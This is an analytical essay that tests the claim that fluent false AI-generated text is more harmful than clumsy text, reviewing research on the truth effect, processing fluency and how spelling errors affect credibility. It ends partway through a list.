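# Are Fluent Falsehoods More Dangerous than Clumsy Ones? Writing Quality and the Harm of False Generated Text

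## The argument and the terms it uses

Natural language generation is the branch of computing concerned with programs that write. Some turn structured data into sentences; a weather service, for example, can generate a forecast from temperatures and wind speeds. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write essays and answer medical questions on request. All of these programs sometimes produce content that neither their source nor the facts support, which researchers call hallucination. Researchers also score generated text for qualities such as correct grammar and ease of understanding, so they need some view of what those qualities are worth when the content is wrong.

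In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), Kees van Deemter, a computational linguist at Utrecht University, argues that if a text lacks veracity, its other virtues, including fluency and clarity, "can only amplify the risks" of reading it. This is because good writing makes a falsehood "more likely to be taken seriously". Van Deemter makes this argument in one sentence of the introduction to an essay about how to classify hallucinations, and does not return to it.

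Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Readers believe fluent falsehoods more often than clumsy ones.
2. Belief in a falsehood leads to harm.
3. So fluency increases the harm that a false text does.
4. So veracity comes before fluency and the other qualities.

Van Deemter leaves the link between belief and harm unstated, presumably because it seems obvious. The original wording about belief is also a little looser, since a reader can take a claim seriously enough to check it without believing it. The larger gap is the jump to the final step, because ranking qualities depends on the sizes of their effects, and the argument includes none. If fluency made false texts two percent more harmful and true texts twice as useful, it would still increase the harm of falsehoods, but a developer might sensibly spend the next month improving the grammar.

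The phrase "can only" has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, good writing never lowers the risk from a false text, whatever its subject and whoever reads it. A single counterexample would refute this, such as a false claim that readers reject because it is worded plainly but would have believed in a muddled version. On the weak reading, good writing raises the risk on average across many texts and readers, which allows for a few exceptions. Van Deemter's wording fits the strong reading, but the reason behind it is about what is "more likely", and a premise about likelihood supports only the weak reading.

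### What the cited survey supports

Van Deemter attaches one citation to the claim, a "cf." to *Machine Generated Text* (2022) by Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor, which appeared in *IEEE Access* in 2023. The paper surveys how attackers could misuse text generators and how defenders could detect the results. The attackers it covers are phishers, propagandists, spammers and sellers of fake reviews, all of whom choose to deceive. Van Deemter's essay, by contrast, is mostly about systems that get things wrong with no attacker involved.

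The closest thing to support is a passage on fooling detection software in the survey by Crothers and colleagues. An attacker can swap characters in a machine-written text until the detector no longer recognises it, but they point out that enough swaps "damage the fluency and credibility" of the text. A phishing email that claims to come from a bank is less useful to the attacker if it is full of typos. This is very close to van Deemter's premise, but Crothers and colleagues make the point in passing and don't measure whether readers believe the text. They suggest that future work might test whether such garbled text still works on its targets.

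They do review experiments with people, but these test whether readers can tell machine-written text from human-written text. Untrained reviewers did no better than chance on text from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and limited training raised their accuracy to 55 percent. Readers can still disbelieve a text that they think a person wrote.

Crothers and colleagues count better text quality among the reasons for urgency, but their summary of the threats stresses scale and targeting. They think machine-written comments may pose a much greater threat than machine-written news articles, partly because many people share articles without reading them, so an incendiary headline and a crowd of agreeing comments may be enough. The citation therefore shows that security researchers share van Deemter's worry about generated text, but not that readers are more likely to believe a falsehood when it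 is better written.

### Fluency, clarity, processing fluency, veracity

*Fluency* here means how grammatical, natural and well formed a text is. When people who rate generated text are given a definition of the word, it is roughly this one. But according to *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), studies of machine translation almost never gave their human raters a proper definition and left them to rely on intuition.

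*Clarity* is how easily a reader can work out what a text means. In *HighRES*, Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos (2019) had people rate machine-written news summaries for fluency and clarity on separate screens. For fluency, the raters judged whether a summary sounded natural and had no grammatical problems. For clarity, they judged whether it was easy to understand, with no doubt about who or what it referred to. One summary, about a football manager, read "dick advocaat has resigned as sunderland manager until the end of the season". It scored 92.8 out of 100 for fluency and 44.3 for clarity. The low clarity score seems fair, since it is unclear what resigning until a date would mean. Across the summaries, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Hardy and colleagues call that weak, which slightly understates it, since differences in one rating account for just under half of the differences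 in the other. Fluent text is usually clear too, but van Deemter's argument covers both qualities, and they could have opposite effects on harm if clear wording also makes a false claim easier to catch.

Psychologists use the term *processing fluency* for the ease a reader feels while taking in a statement. Good grammar can produce this feeling, and so can large print or having read the same claim before. Rating guidelines often mix this sense of fluency with the one that describes the text itself. *LingGen* (2024) says that a fluent text "should be effortless to process", which describes the reader's experience more than the text, and *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) defines fluency partly by how easily a text conveys information. Both exclude accuracy from the rating, and *LingGen* told its raters to ignore factual correctness.

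The mix-up matters because most of the laboratory evidence on ease and belief is about processing fluency, and even there, different sources of ease are not interchangeable. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) separated the ease of making out the letters (perceptual fluency) from the ease of grasping the meaning (conceptual fluency). In their first experiment, 132 people rated trivia statements on a six-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Some statements paraphrased something the participant had read earlier in the session, and the statements also varied in how sharply they stood out against their background.

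In *The Divided Tribes of Fluency*, Wänke and Undorf (2024) challenge the older idea that ease has the same effects wherever it comes from. They use findings like these: repeated content raised the average rating from 4.09 to 4.52, and sharp contrast raised it from 4.26 to 4.36, about a quarter as much.

Repetition and contrast are unrelated to grammar, since a misspelled slogan can be very familiar and a flawless sentence can be printed in pale yellow type. A misspelling also reflects on the writer, whereas faint print reflects on the printer. So an experiment showing that repetition makes claims seem truer gives a reason to suspect that polish does too, but it doesn't measure how large the effect of polish is.

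Van Deemter defines *veracity* to mean that a text "speaks the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth", so a text can lack veracity without containing a falsehood. If a weather forecast leaves out a hurricane, every sentence in it may be true, and listeners will still conclude that no hurricane is coming. Van Deemter's claim is about texts that lack veracity, but the reason offered for it mentions only falsehoods, and it is not obvious that polish helps an omission in the way it might help a lie. Van Deemter also separates output that matches its input from output that is true in the world. Truth in the world is what matters for harm, since a program that faithfully reports the reading of a broken thermometer matches its input but still misinforms people about the weather.

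### From text to harm

A false text does harm only when someone reads it, believes it and acts on it in a way that causes damage. *What to Believe?*, a study of brain activity during credibility judgments, uses as its main example a person on social media who decides within minutes or even seconds whether a message looks credible, then likes it or passes it on. Passing it on exposes the next reader, who may also believe it and act on it.

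Van Deemter's reason concerns only whether readers believe a falsehood. Writing quality could also matter before and after that. An editor may reject a clumsy version before the public sees it, and a clear instruction is easier to carry out than a garbled one. Whether a falsehood causes harm once believed depends mostly on its subject. Vogel's participants, for example, rated a statement about where Gulliver went on his second voyage, and a person misinformed about that will come to no harm.

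Medicine is different. Take the claim that antibiotics work against influenza. They do not, because influenza is a virus and antibiotics act on bacteria. A reader who believes the claim may take leftover pills, get the side effects and none of the benefit, and put off seeing a doctor. Here is that claim written well and badly, with a true one of the same shape below it:

| | Fluent | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|
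| False | Antibiotics work against influenza, because they kill the virus that causes it. | Antibiotics works against influensa, becuase they kills the virus what causes it. |
| True | Antibiotics work against strep throat, because they kill the bacteria that cause it. | Antibiotics works against strep throte, becuase they kills the bacteria what cause it. |

The two false sentences make the same claim at the same length and with the same confidence, but the clumsy one has five mistakes that the fluent one doesn't. If readers of the fluent sentence believe the claim more than readers of the clumsy one do, the premise holds for this claim. A proper test would repeat the comparison with many claims and many readers.

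### The experiment the claim calls for

Let B be average belief. The premise is that B(false, fluent) − B(false, clumsy) is greater than zero, which strictly needs only the top row of the table. The bottom row matters later in the argument, because a ranking of veracity over fluency has to take into account what fluency does for true texts. If fluency raises belief in true and false claims by the same amount, readers have become more trusting but no worse at telling them apart. If it raises belief in false claims more, readers' *discernment*, the gap B(true) − B(false), has shrunk.

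Research on false news already measures belief in true claims as well as false ones. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News, A Meta-Analysis of News Judgments* pools experiments in which participants rate both true headlines and fact-checked false ones. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), an experiment on briefing people about misinformation, shows why both ratings are useful. On a seven-point scale, average belief in false claims was 3.03 without a briefing and 2.80 with the full one. Belief in true claims stayed at about 5.08, so the briefing did not make people doubt everything, which the ratings of false claims alone could not have ruled out.

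Comparing fluent truths with fluent falsehoods cannot test the premise, though it is easily mistaken for a test. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote fluent fabrications, including one featuring a Chinese dynasty that never existed, and matched them to true summaries in length, tone and scholarly style. Readers who saw no label or other signal rated the fabrications 6.28 out of 10 for factuality and the true summaries 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues call this the "Fluency Trap" and infer that readers were treating polish as a sign of truth.

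Maybe they were, and a couple of participants said something like it afterwards. But every text in the study was polished. Readers who knew nothing about the subject and guessed near the middle of the scale would have produced much the same numbers, and Zhang and colleagues had excluded anyone who reported expert knowledge. The unlabelled texts also differed in topic, since the fabrications were about silk and matcha and the true text was about quantum computing.

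Greškovičová, Masaryk and colleagues (2022), in *Superlatives, clickbaits, appeals to authority, poor grammar, or boldface*, came closer. They showed 300 Slovak secondary-school students short health messages that filled three of the four cells: true and clean, true with three small grammar mistakes, and false and clean. The false message claimed that beans raise intelligence through an invented substance, "iqmerctin". Mistakes did not lower trust in the true messages. No student saw the false message with mistakes, which is the cell that van Deemter's claim most depends on.

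Filling all four cells takes some care. The quick way to make a fluent version is to have a language model tidy up a clumsy one, but *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) documents that models can change how certain a claim sounds as they rewrite it. If "may" becomes "is", readers might believe the claim more for reasons unrelated to grammar. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) does cross supported and refuted claims with rewriting for grammar and fluency, using prompts that told the model to preserve the meaning. Human checkers agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. The study also uses AI models to judge whether claims are true, and their reactions may be nothing like a reader's.

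Each participant should read some good writing and some bad. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that the effects of ease of processing depend less on its absolute level than on how it compares with other material. Someone who reads only clean sentences may never notice that they are clean. However, nobody should see the same claim in both versions, because Vogel and colleagues found that people believe a claim more when they have already encountered it in other words.

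## How ease of reading affects judgments of truth

For almost fifty years, psychologists have run experiments close to the one needed to test van Deemter's premise. They make a claim easier or harder to take in without changing what it asserts, then ask people whether it is true. People tend to find the easier version a little truer, a tendency known as the *truth effect*. Most of the experiments make a claim easier by repeating it or changing how it looks on a screen, so how far the results apply to good writing depends on why the effect happens.

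### From ease to belief

The standard explanation is that when a statement is easy to process, for whatever reason, the reader feels that ease and takes it as a sign that the statement is true.

Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, explains why people treat ease of reading as evidence of truth. The paper lists five things people consider when they judge a claim: whether others believe it, whether it fits what they already know, whether it is coherent, whether there is evidence for it, and whether the source is credible. A reader can check each of these slowly, by looking up a survey or working through the evidence, or quickly, by relying on how smoothly the claim reads. The quick check has some basis, because people hear popular beliefs often, which makes those beliefs easy to process, and have more difficulty processing claims that contradict something they know. Reber and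 Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that ease is a reliable guide as long as most of the statements a person meets are true.

People notice that a statement feels easy to process much better than they notice why. In one experiment that Schwarz describes, participants watched a video of a group discussion and then estimated how many people shared an opinion they had heard in it. Those who heard the opinion once estimated 57 percent. Those who heard it from three different speakers estimated 72 percent, which is reasonable. But those who heard one speaker repeat it three times estimated 67 percent, almost as high, though only one person had expressed it.

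Ease can also make either a claim or its opposite more believable. Another team asked some people whether it was true that the singer Nick Cave "is alive", and asked others whether it was true that he "is dead". Adding the same portrait of Cave made both groups more likely to answer yes. The portrait isn't evidence for either claim, but it makes Cave easier to picture.

If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear once people trace the feeling of ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, and Schwarz reports that it does. Readers who realise that a text is hard to read because of its font stop holding the difficulty against the content. It is unclear what this predicts for prose. A reader who notices that a text is well written might discount the ease of reading it, but might also conclude that a careful writer gets facts right, and so find the claim more believable.

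### Repetition, print and rhyme

The first experiment used repetition. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave students 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and asked how certain they were that each was true or false. The statements were plausible, but few students would have known whether they were true. One false statement was that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947 (it was founded in 1949). The students did this three times, two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared in every session, and the others were new each time. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the new ones stayed level. Ratings rose for repeated statements that were false as well as for those that were true.

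A student might also believe a repeated statement because they remember it, not because it feels easier to read. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, therefore varied how easy statements were to read without repeating them. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see but still legible. The students called the paler statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones significantly more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

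McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) rewrote rhyming sayings so that they kept their meaning but no longer rhymed. "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", for example, became "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". Each group of participants saw only one version of a given saying, and participants rated the rhyming versions as more accurate. Rhyme is closer to good prose than repetition or colour is, because it makes a sentence easier to read through the writer's choice of words.

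People tend to judge a saying as more accurate when it rhymes. Reber and Unkelbach illustrate this with "Birds of a feather flock together" and "Birds of a feather flock conjointly", which is a poor comparison because most English speakers have heard the first many times and hardly anyone says "conjointly". A better pair is "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" and "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". But a saying about drink is not true or false in the way that a claim about antibiotics is, so a preference for the rhyming version doesn't show that rhyme would make readers believe a factual error.

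### How large the repetition effect is

Repetition is the only source of ease that researchers have studied often enough to give a good estimate of its effect on judgments of truth. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, with an effect size of g = 0.37 (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). This means the average ratings differed by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if repetition had no effect.

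The 0.37 figure includes a correction for missing studies. There were fewer small experiments with weak or negative results than expected, which suggests that researchers left some unpublished. Without the correction, Ye and colleagues got 0.57 with one standard formula and 0.64 with another. They caution that the correction is less accurate when studies differ as much as these do, so 0.37 may be somewhat too high or too low.

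The effect of repetition was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Repetition therefore raises belief in falsehoods, as van Deemter's premise would require if polish works the same way. But it doesn't clearly make people worse at telling true statements from false ones, because it raises belief in true ones too.

The average hides a lot of variation:

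| Condition | Effect of repetition (g) |
|---|---|
| People only read or heard the statement the first time | 0.47 |
| People did an unrelated task with it, such as rating its interest | 0.42 |
| People judged its truth the first time | 0.10 |
| Ordinary statements, mostly trivia | 0.41 |
| News headlines | 0.17 |
| No hint about whether the statement was true | 0.43 |
| A hint at first exposure that it was true | 0.70 |
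| A hint at first exposure that it was false | −0.18 |

These subgroup figures do not adjust for other differences between the studies, but the contrast between judging truth and doing something else remained when Ye and colleagues adjusted for them. The interval around the 0.10 includes zero. One explanation is that people who consider whether a claim is true recall what they know about it, and then rely less on how easy it feels. The protection seems to wear off after about two days. That would explain why Hasher's students, who came back two weeks later, showed the effect even though they had judged the truth of every statement from the start.

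General warnings did much less. When experimenters told people before they read that some statements might be false, the repetition effect was 0.34, against 0.44 without the warning, and the difference was not reliable. Identifying the specific false statements worked better, and on average people then rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. The way experimenters identified them seems to matter. When corrections came after the whole first reading, the effect was −0.90. With simple "false" labels it was 0.27, which Ye and colleagues could not distinguish from the effect without labels. There were only seven estimates for corrections and five for labels, so both figures are tentative.

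The effect was less than half as large for headlines as for trivia, and headlines are more like false generated text. Researchers usually pick trivia that participants can't answer, so ease has the most room to influence their ratings, but they were less careful to do this with headlines. Ye and colleagues also suggest that the look of a social media post may make people more wary. Earlier experiments found the effect even among people who had the relevant knowledge, though it was unreliable for wildly implausible claims.

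### Ease that stands out

Ease of reading may affect whether people believe a statement only when the statements around it are harder to read. Wänke and Hansen describe a 2008 experiment, which they ran variations on with Alice Dechêne. Participants read a series of statements in either strong or weak colour contrast, followed by one in the same contrast or the opposite one. When the contrast changed, people rated the clear statement as more likely to be true than the faint one. When it stayed the same, they rated clear and faint statements as equally likely to be true.

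Dechêne and colleagues found the same pattern with repetition in 2009. Repeated statements seemed truer when they were mixed with new ones, but not when the whole list consisted of repeats. Presumably people still found the repeats easy to read, but had nothing harder to compare them with. Wänke and Hansen liken this to picking up a barbell that looks heavy. People don't notice the weight if it is as heavy as they expected, but they notice at once if it turns out to be plastic.

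Expectations can matter more than ease of reading. In a memory experiment that Reber and Unkelbach summarise, participants read real words, pronounceable made-up words such as "hension", and awkward ones such as "stofwus". They read the real words most easily, but they most often had the false impression of having seen words like "hension" before, apparently because they hadn't expected meaningless words to be so easy to read.

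The pooled data don't show how far this applies to truth judgments. Only five of the 366 effect sizes that Ye and colleagues collected came from experiments in which one group saw only repeated statements and another saw only new ones. Their average was 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is compatible with no effect or with a larger one than usual.

If Wänke and Hansen are right, the harm from fluent falsehoods depends partly on what else people are reading. Someone who spends the day with a chatbot sees almost nothing but clean prose, so the fluency of any one answer should add little to its credibility. A clean message in an inbox full of sloppy ones would gain more. Part of the difference would come from readers believing the sloppy messages less, since Wänke and Hansen think that in mixed lists people judge repeated statements to be truer and new ones less true. Van Deemter's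 premise could then hold whenever a reader compares a fluent falsehood with a clumsy one, but making every false text fluent at once would increase belief by less than that comparison suggests.

### Learning to distrust ease

People can also learn to draw the opposite conclusion from ease. Christian Unkelbach showed this in 2007 with experiments that Reber and Unkelbach later described. Participants first saw statements they already knew to be true or false, such as "A day has 24 h" and "Aluminum is heavier than gold". One group saw the true statements in strong contrast and the false ones in weak contrast, and a second group saw the reverse. Both groups then judged whether obscure statements were true. The first group showed the usual tendency to believe statements that were easy to read, while the second was more likely to believe those that were hard to read.

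In a further experiment, participants learned to associate strong colour contrast with falsehood, then judged a mixture of repeated and new statements. They rated the repeated statements as less likely to be true, although the training had not involved repetition. This suggests that they had learned to associate falsehood with ease of reading in general, not just with colour contrast.

Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) found that teaching people to distrust one kind of ease doesn't always make them distrust others. They taught people that strong contrast went with falsehood, then gave them statements that varied in both contrast and repetition. People applied the lesson only to contrast and still judged repeated statements to be truer. It was also harder to teach people to distrust ease when the training used repetition. Text outside a laboratory nearly always offers several kinds of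 ease at once, so this narrower result is probably the better guide to how people judge it.

The question people are answering can change how they interpret ease of reading. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can make the same sort of information seem both more true and more fake.

Reber and Unkelbach compare the learned reversal to reading murder mysteries, where experienced readers know that the obvious suspect never did it. Readers of machine-written text could likewise learn that smooth prose is no guide to truth, or even that it is a sign of falsehood. But Unkelbach's participants knew which training statements were false, and the print perfectly predicted which ones they were. A person who asks a chatbot about a medicine would have far less to learn from, because they often never find out that the answer was wrong, and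 even when they do, most of the other fluent answers they have read were probably right.

### Whether difficulty makes people check

If people accept claims more readily when the text is easy to read, they might stop and check when it is hard to read. That would strengthen van Deemter's argument, because readers would then scrutinize a clumsy falsehood more closely as well as believe it less.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2008 study in which Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Schwarz recounts that the instructions warned participants that some questions might have no correct answer if taken literally, gave an example, and asked them to write "can't say" for such questions. Some participants read the question in black Arial and others in a grey, brush-like script.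 Of those who read it in Arial, 88 percent missed the mistake and answered "two", compared with 52 percent of those who read it in the script.

That is a much bigger difference than colour contrast made to judgments about Chilean cities, but it doesn't necessarily mean that people worked harder. Schwarz's explanation is that Moses feels familiar in a question about the Bible, and hard-to-read print weakens that sense of familiarity. Readers might then notice the error without any extra checking. The two percentages also concern only a faulty question, and more scrutiny helps readers only if it catches errors without also leading them to reject sound questions.

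The broader idea that hard-to-read fonts make people think more carefully has not held up well. It became popular through a 2007 experiment in which students solved more arithmetic puzzles when the font was hard to read. Each puzzle had a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many puzzles people solved, though they took slightly longer when the font was hard to read.

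Meyer's result doesn't refute Song and Schwarz's, because noticing that Moses is the wrong man is a different task from working out the price of a ball. But it removes most of the reason to expect their finding to extend to other kinds of checking. To reject the claim that antibiotics work against influenza, a reader has to know why they don't, or look it up. An ugly font doesn't give readers that knowledge or make them much more willing to look for it, and there is no obvious reason why bad grammar would do better. The argument that clumsy falsehoods are safer therefore has to rest mainly or entirely on readers believing them less, rather than checking them more.

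### Print, meaning and good prose

How much less people would believe a clumsy falsehood than a fluent one depends on which kind of ease good writing provides. The two experiments by Vogel and colleagues are the most useful here because they compare perceptual fluency (ease of seeing the letters) with conceptual fluency (ease of grasping the meaning). In the first experiment, higher-contrast text raised truth ratings only about a quarter as much as repeated content did.

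Contrast had little effect on judgments of truth even though people could easily see it. When Vogel and colleagues had another 132 people rate how pretty the same statements looked, higher contrast raised the average rating from 3.44 to 4.44, while repeated content made no difference. So people treated contrast as relevant to how a statement looks and mostly irrelevant to whether it is true.

In the second experiment, 102 people saw each statement for five seconds and learned only after it had disappeared whether they had to judge its truth or its appearance, so they had reason to attend to both. Repeated content raised truth ratings from 3.79 to 4.61, and higher contrast raised them from 4.08 to 4.32. Both effects were larger than in the first experiment, but the effect of repetition was still more than three times that of contrast. Vogel and colleagues think that contrast might have a larger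 effect when people have no better cue.

Good prose provides some conceptual ease and some perceptual ease. Schwarz counts a message's complexity, its fit with its context and the reader's prior knowledge as conceptual, and fonts, handwriting and foreign accents as perceptual. Spelling is harder to classify. In the clumsy sentence about antibiotics from the previous section, "influensa" may slow readers for an instant while they recognise the word, but "the virus what causes it" hardly obscures the meaning. Most readers would understand the whole sentence almost as quickly as the correct one, so its five mistakes might reduce its conceptual ease very little. A tangled sentence with perfect spelling, in which the reader can't tell what kills what, would be much harder to understand.

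This suggests that the research on ease supports van Deemter's point about clarity better than the point about fluency. If small grammar and spelling mistakes act mainly like pale print, correcting them should have a small effect on belief. Making a muddled claim easy to follow could have a larger one. Vogel and colleagues expect that some sources of ease work on both levels, and they leave testing these sources to future research.

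Unkelbach and Rom proposed a serious rival to this explanation in 2017. They argued that repeated claims seem true because they match connections already in the reader's memory, and that ease has nothing to do with it. In one of their studies, people who had read that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera responded faster to the statement that *Falstaff* was his last opera, a sign that it had become easier to process, but believed it less. That shouldn't happen if ease produces belief. Vogel and colleagues reply that response times reflect both how easy a sentence is to see and how easy it is to understand, and that fitting a statement into what readers already know is itself a form of conceptual fluency.

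The difference between the two accounts may matter little for repetition, but it matters for prose. If repetition works by leaving traces in memory, that process can't make a well-written falsehood more believable to a reader who has never seen it before, and the g of 0.37 can't be used to estimate the effect of good writing. The remaining evidence comes from print contrast, which has a small effect, and from rhyming sayings, most of which can't be checked. Those experiments make the premise plausible for single sentences about things people don't know, especially when easier and harder sentences appear side by side. None of them compared a grammatical false claim with an ungrammatical version of it, or asked people to judge a text as long as an ordinary chatbot answer.

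## What spelling and grammar mistakes do to credibility

Writing quality can also affect belief by changing how much readers trust the writer, regardless of how easy the text is to read. Readers of the clumsy sentence about antibiotics may decide that its writer is unreliable on medicine and discount the message. If this effect is strong, spelling and grammar could matter much more than the experiments with pale print suggest.

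### What readers conclude about the writer

The conclusion readers draw about a writer depends on the kind of mistake. In a University of Haifa experiment, *The Effect of Types of Language Mistakes* (2024), each of 325 participants read one of six versions of a Facebook post that differed only in their mistakes. Participants tended to attribute typing slips to haste and to see the writer as rash. They attributed misspellings to limited ability and saw the writer as less intelligent.

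Typing mistakes can make a writer seem less expert without making them seem less trustworthy. Cox, Cox and Cox (2017), in *To Err is Human?*, showed 272 American adults a review of a fictitious stomach-acid drug. The review contained typing slips ("wsa" for "was"), phonetic misspellings ("sevral") or no mistakes. Typing slips lowered the reviewer's perceived expertise by about a third of a standard deviation. Misspellings lowered it by nearly as much, though that drop could be due to chance. Neither kind of mistake had an overall effect on how trustworthy (honest, sincere and dependable) readers found the reviewer.

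Readers who generally trust other people rated the reviewer who made typing slips as much less trustworthy than the one who misspelled words. Cox and colleagues suggest that a typing slip shows carelessness in someone who knows better, whereas a misspelling may come from poor schooling or dyslexia. Readers who trust people less ignored both kinds of error. So a bad speller can seem ignorant but honest, which is fine in a review of a stomach remedy but doesn't help much with a claim about how antibiotics work.

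Mistakes can also suggest that the writer is an impostor. *MisSpans* (2026), which describes how to mark the false passages in fake news stories, treats spelling and grammar errors as a warning sign because genuine news organisations usually proofread. This inference works only where readers expect proofreading. Cox and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people forgave mistakes in an email more readily when they thought the sender was writing in a second language or on a phone.

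It is less clear what readers conclude from mistakes when they know a program wrote the text. According to *Beyond Words* (2025), most earlier studies of chatbots' typing errors found that they made the chatbot seem less human. But a reader can find a chatbot less human and still believe its answer.

### Thinking less of the writer without doubting the claim

Researchers often use "credibility" to mean the reader's opinion of the writer, belief in the claim, or willingness to act on it. Spelling mistakes can lower the first without changing the other two. If a plumber texts that "teh stopcock is under the sink", the customer may think the plumber is sloppy but will still look under the sink. Van Deemter's premise is about belief, so an experiment that measures only opinions of the writer doesn't test it.

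In *If You're House Is Still Available, Send Me an Email*, Boland and Queen (2016) asked 83 people to imagine looking for a housemate and to read 12 emails from candidates. Some emails were clean, some had two to four typos, and some had two to four mix-ups such as "your" for "you're". Both kinds of mistake lowered ratings of the writer on a ten-item scale that covered friendliness, intelligence, trustworthiness and other qualities. Answers to the ten items were so closely correlated that Boland and Queen treat them as one overall impression, good or bad. They did not ask whether participants believed the claims in the emails, such as one candidate's claim to like tennis and old school rap.

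The Haifa experiment did measure acceptance of the claims in the post, and found that mistakes reduced it *indirectly*, meaning that mistakes went with a lower opinion of the writer, which in turn went with less acceptance. This is the route described above, but it is weaker evidence than a plain difference in belief between people who read clean and faulty posts. The experimenters assigned the mistakes at random but could not assign the opinions, so some participants may have thought worse of the writer because they disliked the claim. An indirect effect can also appear when average acceptance hardly differs between the groups.

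### How much trust a misspelling costs

The best estimates of the effect's size come from two experiments in Britain that used advice about multiple sclerosis. For *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness*, Witchel, Thompson and colleagues (2020) edited nine short texts, mostly from forums and health websites, to look like answers on a patient forum. They made versions with five misspellings, with five words or phrases in capitals, and with both. Each of 301 participants read one version of each text and rated it on a slider from "completely untrustworthy" (recorded as 0) to "completely trustworthy" (recorded as 100).

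Five misspellings lowered the rating by 8.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 6.1 to 11.6), and capitals lowered it by 6.4. Together they lowered it by 14.3, close to the sum of the separate effects.

*Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* (Witchel, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes a follow-up with 100 participants that varied the number of misspellings. Two misspellings lowered scores by 5.9 points and five by 13.5, or about three points each. So readers kept penalizing the author for mistakes after the first. In the larger experiment, though, five misspellings lowered scores by only about 1.8 points each, so three is probably too high.

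The researchers planned both experiments on the assumption that ratings would have a standard deviation of about 25 points. If so, five misspellings lowered ratings by roughly 0.35 standard deviations in the larger experiment and 0.54 in the smaller one. Repetition raises belief by 0.37 standard deviations and clear print by about 0.13, so conspicuous misspellings may matter as much as repetition and more than clear print. The content of the texts mattered more than spelling or grammar mistakes, since the most and least trusted texts were more than 25 points apart in both experiments.

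The experimenters designed the study so that spelling would matter. They chose a disease that healthy participants would know little about and used misspellings that were easy to notice, such as "pisitive" and "theere". An anonymous forum post also gives readers little else to judge by. In the follow-up, the experimenters asked 30 more people how they had decided. Nearly half mentioned spelling or grammar, while only a fifth mentioned something they already knew.

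The slider also combines belief with willingness to act. Participants were instructed that a text was trustworthy if "you would be prepared to act upon it", and that a rating in the middle meant they would want more proof. In the 2022 experiment, five misspellings would lower a typical text's rating from about 48 to 34. That drop could mean that readers believed the text less, or that they believed it about as much but were more reluctant to act on it. Either reaction would make a false text less dangerous.

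### Experiments where mistakes made little difference

Two experiments that measured belief more directly found little or no effect. Greškovičová and colleagues asked Slovak students "To what extent do you believe this message?" on a scale from 1 to 5. True messages averaged 3.52 without mistakes and 3.45 with three small grammar mistakes, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations that could easily be chance. The false message, which had no mistakes, averaged 2.79. The messages were at most 35 words long, so the mistakes were closer together than in the multiple sclerosis texts. In earlier focus groups, Slovak students had said that grammar mistakes made a message less credible, so apparently people mind mistakes more when asked about them than when reading.

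The largest experiment, a Brazilian study by Gramacho, Garcia and colleagues (2022) titled *If You Make a Mistake, Fix It*, gave 1,648 people a short report on who should be vaccinated against yellow fever, adapted from the Ministry of Health. The report appeared either on G1, a major Brazilian news site, or as an unsigned WhatsApp message. It had five versions: one without mistakes, one with minor grammar mistakes, one with serious ones, and two without mistakes but labelled "Corrected two hours ago" or "Updated two hours ago". Each participant read one version and rated how accurate, authentic and believable it was.

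The version people read had no reliable effect on credibility. About 330 people read each one, so an effect as large as the one in the British experiments would very probably have shown up. People did find the report more credible on G1 than on WhatsApp.

Gramacho and colleagues then looked at G1 alone and found one reliable difference. The report labelled as corrected scored 6.27 out of 7, and the one with serious mistakes scored 5.83. They take this as a sign that serious mistakes damage a news site's credibility. But the label itself may have reassured readers. The fair comparison is between the report with serious mistakes and the clean one without a label, and that difference was not reliable. The gap between the corrected report and the one with serious mistakes also came from participants with higher education. On WhatsApp, the version with serious mistakes scored slightly higher than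 the corrected one, 5.71 to 5.54.

There are several possible reasons why the British experiments found an effect and these two did not:

- **Readers may not have noticed the mistakes.** In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, people whose task was to find the errors in two texts caught only 54 percent of them, and only 33 percent of the spelling errors. Gramacho and colleagues did not check whether anyone had spotted theirs.
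- **Readers may have had little reason for doubt.** The Brazilian report averaged 5.86 out of 7 for credibility, and vaccination against yellow fever was not controversial in Brazil.
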